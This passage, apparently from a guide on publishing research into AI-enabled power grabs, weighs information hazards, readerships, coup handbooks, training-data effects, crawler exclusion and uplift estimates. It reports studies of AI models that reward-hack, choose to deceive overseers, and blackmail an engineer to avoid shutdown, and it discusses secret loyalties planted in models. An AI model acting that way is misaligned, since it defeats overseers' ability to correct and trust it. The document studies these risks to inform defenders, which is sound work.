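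Showing that somebody could find the information does not show that the actor already has it. Confusing the two is the most common source of false reassurance. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. They showed that two able students could do it, but many people who might have misused the model could not have built it. Publishing the students' version removed that obstacle.

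For the invented draft on government AI contracts, suppose the actor is the head of government, with eighteen months left in office. Part A passes this check easily, because a government lawyer could explain its general point in a morning. The head of government might not have thought to ask, but a general discussion of contract law would do little to prompt the question.

Part B names a contract clause that the head of government could obtain within a day. But they have no reason to request that contract out of hundreds until someone tells them it matters, so Part B fails the third step. Taken line by line, Part C might pass the first three steps if each action in the sequence has a precedent in a history book. It fails the fourth because the head of government may not have months to assemble the sequence, or anyone they can safely ask.

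The check can also show that withholding information is pointless. If the researcher wrote that the head of an AI company might give a model a secret loyalty, the heads of AI companies would learn nothing from it. Leaving the sentence out would only keep the idea from legislators and auditors who might not have heard of it.

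## Finding out who will read it

The researcher can usefully imagine the head of government with eighteen months left in office reading the institute's report, but it would have many other readers, most of whom would mean no harm. A warning helps only if someone who can act on it reads it, so the researcher needs to list the likely readers and consider what each could do with the text.

### What each reader could do

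| Reader | Could help by | Could do harm by |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Guarding models against tampering, reporting misconduct | Tampering with a model themselves |
| AI company leaders | Accepting audits and limits on their own access | Getting rid of such limits early |
| Officials and legislators | Correcting contracts, holding hearings, passing laws | Leaving a convenient gap open |
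| Journalists | Asking who controls a system and under what rules | Publicising the most alarming part |
| Other researchers | Checking the analysis, testing defences | Adding details that the author left out |
| Plotters | Nothing | Using it to plan |

Only the plotters have settled intentions. Everyone else could do harm mainly because of the position they hold, or through carelessness.

Company staff have the most direct options. Davidson told AXRP that employees should decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and should look for positive evidence that nobody is giving the company's models a secret loyalty. He also pointed out that security teams have focused on preventing model theft, whereas guarding against secret loyalties requires preventing unauthorized changes to models. A security engineer can act on that without knowing how any particular plot would work. Davidson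 is nervous about staff secretly sabotaging a training run to keep a loyalty out, because doing that is so similar to putting one in.

For officials, he suggested finding out who has legal authority over buying automated military systems, and drafting contracts between governments and AI companies. Part A of the draft is for these readers, while Part B is useful to far fewer people, perhaps a dozen in one ministry.

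### Readers on both sides

Some defenders are also capable of a power grab. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI companies are the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and called this "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power that a few company heads had acquired almost by accident.

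So a company leader can be receptive to the subject. But statements suggesting this are easy to make, and they don't show what the leader would do after reading about a specific way to get around their own board.

Davidson thinks it quite likely that heads of AI companies will want somewhat more power, and sees few effective checks on them. He is less sure that one would take a step as egregious as installing a secret loyalty. If he is right, most of the leaders who read a report on power grabs will be undecided, and its tone could influence what they decide. He told AXRP that talking explicitly about coups helps people think clearly but often sounds like "pointing fingers to individuals". For secret loyalties he prefers the term "system integrity", which means that a system does what its makers say it does and nobody has tampered with it. A company can treat that as a selling point, because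 an army will want proof of it before buying. But a legislator who sees "system integrity" in a title may think the paper is about software bugs.

Powerful readers can also use a warning against one another. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that some remedies may only shift the danger from one actor to another. Audits for secret loyalties make a coup by a company harder, but they could also weaken companies as a check on the government. Government oversight of AI companies has the opposite problem. A head of government could therefore accurately quote a report on company coups to justify taking control of a company. A draft that covers only one side is easier to use this way, so the institute should also say what limits the government should accept.

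### Who has read such work

J. D. Vance, the American vice president, is the best-known reader of detailed writing about AI risk. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. In May, Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about it for the *New York Times* (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). When Vance appeared on Douthat's podcast later that month, he said he was worried about AI and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

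Vance didn't name the paper, but it's fairly safe to assume he meant *AI 2027*, since it was the occasion for Kokotajlo's appearance as the guest. The evidence that Vance read it is his own unprompted remark.

It is less clear what he took from it. He was willing to discuss a pause in AI development, but he fitted the scenario into Washington's existing concern about China, worrying that China would not pause too. People who followed the interview disagreed about whether this was a success for the authors. Some thought officials had mainly learned from the scenario to fear losing a race with China, while others were impressed that a vice president would mention a pause at all.

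In *AI #117*, an issue of his newsletter, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the episode as encouragement to write essays, since someone like Vance might read them. The scenario form of *AI 2027* probably helped it find readers. Eli Lifland, another of its authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose a scenario partly because it reaches a wide audience, feels more real than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end. More than a million people read *AI 2027* within weeks. A report on government contracts will not have a million readers, and doesn't need them if the aim is to correct a clause, but building a public consensus does take a wide readership.

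*AI 2027* is mostly about AI systems escaping human control, so Vance's remark doesn't show that officials read research on coups. The evidence is better for AI companies. Anthropic based one of its audit scores on Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval*, so somebody there read his work. Amodei's essay is weaker evidence, because anyone in his job could have reached the same worry without reading Davidson and colleagues. Public examples of a minister or legislator citing research on AI-enabled coups are hard to find.

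One reason may be that people take little interest in coups until one happens. Lawfare, an outlet on national security law, did not review Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* when the book arrived in 2014. Its reviewer blamed a general lack of interest in coups among intellectuals and policymakers, and reviewed the book in 2016, within a day of the attempted coup in Turkey. A warning about AI may likewise go unread until an event makes it topical, when there is less time to act on it.

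### Luttwak's handbook

The closest older equivalent of a published pathway is Edward Luttwak's 1968 handbook on coups. Its chapters cover what a coup is, when one is possible, and how to strategize, plan and execute one. In the preface to the latest revision, *Coup d'État* (Luttwak, 2016), he counts seven editions in English and nineteen in other languages, including Arabic and Russian.

The original preface compares the book to a cookery book because it would let any enthusiastic layperson with the right ingredients carry out a coup. Luttwak acknowledged that a handbook would endanger its readers if it was bad and might cause upheavals if it was good. He answered that coups were already common, and that if more people learned how to stage them, this would be "a step toward the democratization of the coup". The remark about democratization is a joke. His point that coups were already common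 is the familiar defence that the information is already available, but frequent coups show only that some officers know how to stage them.

By 2016 he gave a different purpose. He wrote that he had never meant to supply a genuine do-it-yourself manual, and had wanted to explain politics in newly independent states whose prospects he thought Western intellectuals absurdly overrated. Both prefaces can be honest if the manual was a satirical device, but a plotter could follow it just as easily.

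Some reviewers enjoyed the book. The *New Yorker* called it "wicked, truthful, and entertaining", in a line that Lawfare quotes. Others were uneasy, and the historian Walter Laqueur recalled in a 1978 foreword that some critics had not known what to make of it. He blamed a near-taboo on studying coups, and the shocking idea that small groups of any political colour could carry one out equally easily once they had learned a few basic lessons. Richard Clutterbuck, who reviewed the book in 1980, rated it highly but thought it incomplete because it gave too little weight to the news media.

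Luttwak says people have occasionally told him that the book guided a particular coup. He mentions documented use in two successive coups in the Philippines but doesn't say who documented it. The earliest case for which he claims firm evidence is from Morocco. On 16 August 1972, fighter jets fired on the plane bringing King Hassan II home from France, but the king survived. Defence minister Mohamed Oufkir, who reportedly gave the order, was dead by the end of the day. Luttwak writes that people searching Oufkir's study found a heavily annotated, blood-spattered copy of the French edition on his desk.

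Luttwak seems to be the only source for this story. He names no witness, document or newspaper, and doesn't explain how he heard of it. Other writers usually cite a *Guardian* profile of Luttwak from December 2015, but its writer could easily have got the story from him. The story has also grown in the retelling. In one online review, bloodied copies turn up on the desks of several dead conspirators.

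Even if the copy existed, it is hard to say how much it helped Oufkir. He was in charge of the kingdom's security, so he had a professional reason to study coups. Firing on the king's plane also fits poorly with the author's view that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much.

Defenders apparently read the handbook too. Security officials from more than one country told Luttwak that it had influenced their precautions against coups. He says only that this "may" be true "to some degree". In its description of the book, his publisher says without qualification that it inspired such precautions around the world.

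If so, many of the people it protected were dictators. Luttwak says that by far the most important precaution is to keep the army, paramilitary forces and other security organisations entirely separate, so that none has a monopoly of force. Syria under Bashar al-Assad had five competing intelligence services even before its civil war. Luttwak adds that the expense leaves a ruler less to spend on winning popularity, which makes unrest and even civil war more likely. A text that makes coups harder is therefore not always good for the people living under the government it protects.

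### Who gains more from the same knowledge

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Latowicki raised a more general version of this problem. He asked whether research that greatly improved public understanding of why countries move between autocracy and democracy would be a good thing. At first sight, it would help people who want to prevent democracy as much as people who want to protect or spread it.

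His example is a discovery that women's rights lead to democracy in the long run. An autocrat who didn't know this might welcome women's rights and eventually lose power as a result, but one who did know might keep women repressed.

But the same knowledge is more useful to the side that has more ways to use it. An autocratic government has far more freedom of action and more resources than its democratic opponents, so Latowicki concludes that a highly detailed understanding would probably entrench autocracies. He thinks the defenders in a liberal democracy may be at least as strong as their opponents. He adds that people who compete for power already learn by trial and error how to get and keep it, which implies that research may teach them less than it teaches everyone else.

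The argument about autocracies is strong where a finding concerns something a ruler controls, such as who may vote, study or own a business. It is weaker where the ruler can't change the cause, or would have to give up too much to do so. Rivals inside the regime can also read the findings. Still, the opposition rarely has an army or a budget, so the findings usually help the ruler more.

In democracies, the argument from trial and error doesn't apply well to AI. Politicians have practised weakening courts and intimidating journalists for centuries, but nobody has yet been able to practise a coup with automated soldiers. An ambitious leader could therefore learn as much from a published analysis as a judge could. The leader may also be able to use it sooner, because a president can give an instruction the same afternoon, while a legislature may need a year to pass an amendment. However, many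 people in a democracy can block an instruction once they know what to look for, and one court ruling may be enough to stop it.

An AI company is internally closer to the autocratic case, although most leading companies are in democracies. If Davidson is right that chief executives face few effective checks, detailed research on taking over a company would help the executive more than the staff. Staff can still resign or go to a regulator or the press. Research on what staff should look for, and on giving outsiders a right to inspect, adds to the freedom of the weaker side.

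For the draft, this favours Part A in a country whose courts can overrule its leader, because a lawyer there can fix the contract and a judge can enforce the correction. In a country without such courts, the same page would mostly show the ruler that the contract leaves room for manoeuvre. The institute can write with the first kind of country in mind, but it can't keep the text there, because texts can be translated, as Oufkir's copy was if he had one.

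### What readership data miss

Lawyers in the dispute over the 2020 US election openly used legal scholarship, but people planning something plainly criminal do not cite what they read. If they haven't cited a text, that is no evidence that they haven't read it.

When evidence of what a plotter read does come out, it tends to come from failures. Zawahiri's message to Atef came out only after al-Qaeda had lost Kabul, and searchers could go through Oufkir's study because his plot had failed and he was dead. Nobody searches the study of a plotter who succeeds, so the known cases make manuals look less useful to plotters than they may be.

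The data also leave out many defenders. A minister may act on a two-page briefing without learning whose research it draws on, and an engineer who quietly changes a model's edit permissions won't announce why. Vance's reading came to light because he happened to talk to someone who had just interviewed Kokotajlo. Download counts don't show who the readers are or how many of them are AI systems.

These gaps make it harder to predict whether plotters will read a report than whether officials will act on it. An author can check expectations about officials against past experience, because at least some officials will say what they have read. The researcher can look up whether any ministry answered the institute's earlier reports, and can ask a few procurement lawyers what they would do after reading Part A. If past reports brought no response, publishing Part B is a poor way to reach the official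 who could correct the clause. The researcher can't find out in the same way whether a plotter read those reports, and has to judge that risk from who holds power and how freely they can act.

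## Allowing for AI systems as readers

A public text can reach an AI model through training or retrieval. Developers train models on text collected from a large part of the web, and this text shapes what the models know and perhaps how they tend to behave. In retrieval, a trained model searches the web while working on a user's request and reads what it finds.

A model trained on a report may retain only the gist, because a single report is a tiny part of a training set. But an AI assistant that can retrieve documents can give people the report's full text on the day it appears, even if they have never heard of it. If the head of government in the invented example asks an assistant which contracts leave a leader the most freedom, the assistant might find Part B of the draft and point them to the clause.

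### Training on texts about misbehaving AI

A model might learn bad behaviour from descriptions of it in its training data. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, published by Hu, Wright and colleagues in January 2025, gave early evidence of this. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it, and found that such documents could make it more or less common. They called the results preliminary. A forum post, *consider keeping your threat models private*, soon concluded that publishing descriptions of AI threats may make AI systems more likely to carry them out.

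Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test on models trained from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which is small by current standards. The models differed in the text about AI they were trained on. For some, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems chose badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 2,671 scenarios, each with a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving overseers or avoiding shutdown.

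The researchers tested the models again after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to be helpful and safe. The second column shows results for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model had read | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
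| Web text plus misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Web text plus misaligned AI, late in training only | 67% | 42% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 9% |

Bad examples did lasting harm only when they appeared late in training. Models trained on them throughout ended up behaving better than models trained on ordinary text, possibly because early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to train away. Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and that effect persisted after post-training.

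The documents about misaligned AI came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or word fragments, which is more than any author could supply. A 20,000-word report has roughly 27,000 tokens, so matching them would take some 200,000 such reports. But a famous paper has more influence than its length suggests, because other people quote and discuss it. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports that Anthropic researchers saw signs in some of their tests that alignment papers from 2024 had influenced a model's behaviour.

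The effect also seems to weaken in larger models with more elaborate post-training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described repeating the experiment with Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of o4-mini. After reasoning training, the documents still had some effect on multiple-choice questions like the original ones, but no significant effect on average on more realistic tasks in which the model acted as an agent. In conversation, a model trained on documents about misaligned AI did as well as or better than one trained on neither kind of document. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, making good behaviour easier to learn.

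*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a small amount of direct training can override much of the effect of extensive reading on a model's behaviour. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. The model then followed the charter 90% of the time when it conflicted with profit. When the researchers changed 2% of the examples in its final training to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

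What a model has read may matter more where its direct training has gaps. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on expectations about AI from sources such as science fiction. Further training on stories about admirable AI and documents about Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a public statement quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That explanation is plausible, but the improvement after further training doesn't prove it.

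Tice and colleagues did not test texts about coups. They told the model that wrote their test questions to leave out cases in which an AI serves evil people, which rules out power grabs. The nearest experiment is *Social Priors* (2026), which trained models on matched sets of documents that differed in how they described the people who use AI. The descriptions changed how much the models trusted and cooperated with others, including types of people the documents did not mention. Writing about power-hungry leaders might therefore make models warier of their users. That would be useful if a general were planning a coup, but it would also inconvenience users with ordinary questions, such as procurement lawyers.

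### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the texts that contain it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology related to biological weapons, again using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the training data for suspicious keywords and, in some versions, had a second program check the flagged documents. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents.

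The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the removed knowledge, and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They were also substantially resistant to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biology text chosen to restore the knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps.

The filtering did not stop models from using retrieved text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped them from using the summaries. But no defence worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the summary.

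O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool may give an attacker little uplift, since the attacker could run the same search. This applies less to a leader who has only a vague aim and lets the model choose which of a thousand documents to read than to someone who already knows what to look for.

This study did not test texts about coups either, and its results may not carry over to them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as willingness to help with harm. The contract clause in Part B is a precise fact, but a capable model could work out the general point in Part A from ordinary writing on constitutional law and procurement. A keyword filter strict enough to remove everything about seizing power would also remove much history and political journalism.

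### What a model needs to know to refuse

Some of that writing is useful for a model to learn from. AI companies have rules against helping with illegitimate seizures of power, and a model can follow such a rule only if it recognises when the rule applies. The models that made repressive software changes in Hall's test may have recognised the purpose and gone ahead anyway, but a model that knows little about how leaders remove checks on their power is even less likely to object.

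Tice and colleagues' results also support teaching over removal, since adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing most text about AI did. In many of the added documents, the AI considers the harmful action and rejects it, so the model learns about the action as well as its rejection. O'Brien and colleagues cite other work in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into behaving badly.

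Documents that explain rules can influence what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which set of rules they had read about beforehand. Some public documents are already written for models, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave and names Claude as its primary audience.

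None of this justifies publishing an operational plan. To refuse, a model has to recognise that an instruction would put a leader above the courts, and a description of the vulnerability class is enough for that. A model that monitors many users for signs of a plot might need more detail, but its developer can get that privately.

An author who publishes mainly to educate models will probably be disappointed. Baines and colleagues found that training documents worked less well when they only described a rule and never showed an AI following it. A developer would have to turn the report into examples, which doesn't require the report to be public. Still, an author can easily add a passage on what an AI system should do when it receives conflicting orders, and human readers need it too.

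### Asking developers to leave a text alone

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that an author puts in a document so that developers can find the document and exclude it from training. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tests for language models. Its makers wanted to keep the test questions out of training data because a model that has already seen the answers will get a misleadingly high score.

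The evidence that developers honour these strings is poor. Users have got Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce the BIG-bench string, which suggests that documents containing it were in the training data. Those documents may have been web pages that only discussed the string, but a filter that searched for it should have removed them too. Google reportedly protects benchmarks by removing text that contains known test questions, with or without a canary string, but this would not keep a policy report out of the training data.

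Even a developer who honours the string will miss copies without it, such as newspaper quotations, translations and blog summaries. Removing every exact copy may not stop a model from reproducing the original wording either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained on* describes retraining models after removing every passage that matched a given text. In many cases, the new model could still complete the text word for word. A canary string also has no effect on retrieval, and on a sensitive report it can create a small attention hazard, because anyone can search for it.

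Robots exclusion covers both routes in principle. A publisher can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, but compliance is voluntary. A 40-day study of 130 self-identified bots on a university's websites found that they complied less with stricter requests. Some types, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file.

Companies also disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a bot fetches a page at a user's request. OpenAI says in its documentation that it may not, and Perplexity agrees, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file, as PPC Land reports. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, ChatGPT's page fetcher reached forbidden pages on more sites than any other AI bot tracked in the first half of 2026. More sites had forbidden it than any other bot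 of its kind, so the count partly reflects how well known it is. A low count for a less familiar bot may mean only that few sites have thought to exclude it.

When excluding AI systems works, it also keeps out defenders. A legislator's assistant who asks an AI model about contract law will not find an excluded report. Robots.txt is also public, so an institute that lists a sensitive file there shows people where to find it.

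Gating the sensitive material, either behind a login or by sending it only to people who ask and whose identity the institute has checked, keeps ordinary crawlers out without relying on a developer's goodwill. But someone with access may forward the file, or upload it to an AI assistant for a summary, in which case the institute has to rely on the AI company's rules for storing and training on users' documents. Gating also loses readers who would have acted on the material but never bother to ask for it.

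The institute could combine a gated file with a public summary written for defenders. The summary would describe the vulnerability class, the warning signs and the remedy, so that an AI model researching the subject for a procurement lawyer would find something useful. But an AI model helping a plotter will find the same page, and if the summary mentions a longer private version, the plotter learns that there is a file worth stealing. No experiment has tested whether such summaries make AI models better at refusing to help with power grabs or at noticing them.

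Canary strings and robots.txt rules are only requests, and an author can go wrong by relying on them to block access. Suppose the researcher puts a canary string on the first page of the draft, disallows crawlers in robots.txt, and feels safe enough to restore the ministry's name. An assistant that ignores robots.txt can still fetch the report for anyone who asks the right question, and people can still read it themselves. An author should therefore include in a public file only what would be acceptable if every AI model could read it.

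Part A meets that standard, so the institute should put a short summary at the top and let search engines and AI systems find it. Part B doesn't, so the ministry's name and the clause belong in a file that only people able to correct the contract can open. Part C should not go online, even behind a login. The researcher can put a canary string on the internal copy in case it leaks, but shouldn't count on anyone looking for it.

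## Estimating the uplift to an attacker

A head of government could learn something new from the institute's report and still be no nearer to seizing power. The relevant measure is the report's uplift, which is how much it would help an attacker succeed. In some fields, researchers can measure uplift by experiment. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a source of help, then compare how many succeed. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the help. Recent experiments have tested AI models, but the same design would work for a text, with half the volunteers getting the report.

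### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind in biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The nonprofit Active Site asked 153 people with very little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

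Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. AI could therefore have been usefully beneficial, made no difference or been a slight hindrance.

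The trial could not narrow this down because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming that 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One step required only choosing the right materials, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this right, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures. Models from 2026 no longer make several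 of the same mistakes, so the 5.2% describes only what novices could do with the models available at the time of the study.

Uplift also depends on the kind of work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on problems they could solve at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts this figure with the result from the laboratory. A report on power grabs would help mainly with thinking and planning, where measured uplift is large. Carrying out the plan is more like the laboratory work, and a good score for the plan is weak evidence that it would succeed.

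*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that leading organisations define uplift in contradictory ways. Some researchers use the word for any improvement in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for the help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks in the real world. Anyone who quotes an uplift figure should therefore specify who was helped, with what task, and compared with what alternative.

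### Why nobody can run this trial for a power grab

Even if researchers knew about every attempted coup and whether its leaders had read a certain report, there would be too few attempts to reliably detect a small uplift. About half of the 491 attempts in the dataset mentioned earlier succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,560 attempts by people who had read the report and as many by people who had not. That total is more than six times the number in the dataset, and none of the attempts in the dataset involved the kind of AI that Davidson and colleagues write about.

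Recruiting volunteers to simulate an attempt doesn't solve the problem, because a head of state or the head of an AI company will not join a study of how well they could overthrow a government. Active Site could use novices because its trial tested what novices could do. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and even teams of biology experts would be harder to recruit than novices. Students could stand in for the leaders, but a text's uplift depends on the reader's office, staff and contacts, which students lack.

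Unlike a volunteer's success in growing cells, the success of a power grab depends on how other people react. A general's coup can fail because a colonel has read the same report, recognises the opening move and refuses an order. A trial that gave the report only to the plotters would measure the uplift from sharing it with them secretly. Publication also informs the people who could resist them, so the uplift could be smaller, or even negative.

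Active Site could also log every search and every message to a model. Plotters, by contrast, hide what they read, as the chapter on readers explained, so nobody can tell which past attempts used a text. Once a text is public, there is also no control group, because anyone might have read it or heard about it from someone who had.

Finally, a prevented coup leaves no trace. If a minister corrects a contract after reading Part A of the draft, the head of government may look for a way to seize power, find none and do nothing. The public record would be the same if the head of government had never been tempted. Because researchers can count only the coups that happen, the historical record understates how often publications prevent them.

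### What can take the place of a trial

Without a trial, the institute could ask experts to estimate the uplift. Active Site's trial allows a rare check on how well this works, because researchers collected predictions before the results came in. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median prediction for how many novices would complete the core tasks.

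| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about the laboratory work did worst. The groups were small, and one trial can't establish that forecasters generally beat specialists. Still, an institute that wants an estimate of uplift should ask forecasters as well as scholars of coups and AI researchers.

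Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The range narrowed considerably after the respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Experts on power grabs can also share their forecasts, but they have no trial results to check them against, so they could agree on an estimate that is wrong.

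Bigger surveys have the same weakness. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. On average, the experts gave centralised power a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. But centralised power is a much broader category than a power grab, and the survey's examples of catastrophe include financial losses above $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues also say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

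Another approach is to have people write plans and let experts grade them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some using a new AI model, Beam, and others using an existing one, Kimi K3. Outside specialists helped write the scoring criteria. The comparison was sensible because people could already use Kimi K3, so the trial measured what releasing Beam would add. The result was not statistically significant, and the developers treated it as one piece of evidence among several.

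Grading power-grab plans is less informative and more dangerous than grading influenza plans. Influenza specialists know which laboratory steps work because people have done them. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the graders would score plans against their own theories. The exercise would also leave the institute with a ranked set of operational plans. A safer version would test only a fragment of the task, such as how much faster people find a gap in an invented contract after reading Part A.

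War games take other people's reactions into account. Retired officers, officials and lawyers could play the two sides, and the organisers could give the draft to only some of the attacking teams. A game might show that a step in Part C would fail because a particular official would refuse to sign, which a survey or a graded plan probably wouldn't show. It can't measure how often that official would refuse. The players don't risk prison or death, so they may be bolder than real plotters. An umpire also has to decide whether the soldiers in the game obey, which is much of what the institute wanted to know. The game would also train its players in planning a coup.

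Real coups avoid these artificial conditions. We can use them to estimate roughly how often attempts happen and succeed, which is a useful check on wild guesses. But, as with Oufkir and Luttwak's handbook, we can learn almost nothing from them about what a text contributed, and all of them depended on human soldiers.

None of these methods gives a very reliable number, but the researcher still has to decide what to release, and any decision implies some estimate of the uplift. Governments sometimes require estimates under similar uncertainty. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks.

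### A break-even calculation

The simplest estimate compares the expected harm publishing causes with the expected harm it prevents. The harm of one successful power grab counts as 1 on both sides, so nobody has to value it in lives or dollars. The figures below are invented, and they must all cover the same country and period.

The expected harm from publishing depends on three quantities. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a capable actor uses the text in an attempt to seize power, and a 10% chance that this actor would not otherwise have known its contents in time. The researcher can estimate the second figure with the claim-by-claim check described earlier. Suppose also that the information, if it is new to the actor, raises their chance of success by 5 percentage points.

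Cost = 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0001

To estimate the benefit of publication, suppose that the baseline risk of a successful power grab is 1%, that publication has a 5% chance of leading somebody to fix the weakness, and that the fix would remove 20% of the risk. The 5% figure depends on how defenders have responded to similar warnings.

Benefit = 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0001

With these guesses, the expected harm and benefit of publishing are equal, at one ten-thousandth of a power grab each. The guesses are deliberately set to balance so that the effect of each one is easy to see. The next table shows which choice comes out better if one guess changes tenfold and the others stay the same.

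| Guess | Starting value | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable actor takes up the text | 2% | Publish | Withhold |
| They would not have known in time | 10% | Publish | Withhold |
| Rise in their chance of success | 5 points | Publish | Withhold |
| Baseline risk | 1% | Withhold | Publish |
| Publication causes a fix | 5% | Withhold | Publish |
| Share of the risk removed | 20% | Withhold | Impossible |

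The last entry is impossible because a fix cannot remove more than all of the risk. Removing all of it would make the benefit five times the cost.

Parry and colleagues found a two-hundredfold range among the middle half of their respondents, so a tenfold error is ordinary here. Errors in different guesses partly cancel. If all six guesses are typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the ratio of benefit to harm will typically be off by a factor of about 15. If every error pushed the same way, which is unlikely, the ratio would be off by a factor of 729. A result of three to one in favour of publishing is therefore inconclusive, but a hundred to one deserves attention.

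The harm formula also leaves out people who would never have attempted a power grab without the text. It assumes that the actor would have tried anyway and that the text only improves their chances. For the people it leaves out, the text raises the chance of success from zero to whatever chance an attempt has. If that were 50%, about the historical rate for coups, the rise would be 50 percentage points instead of 5, and the estimated harm would be ten times higher. The opportunists whom Davidson and colleagues worry about are the most likely to fall into this group. The formula also ignores failed attempts, which can still kill people.

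### Putting in Davidson's estimate

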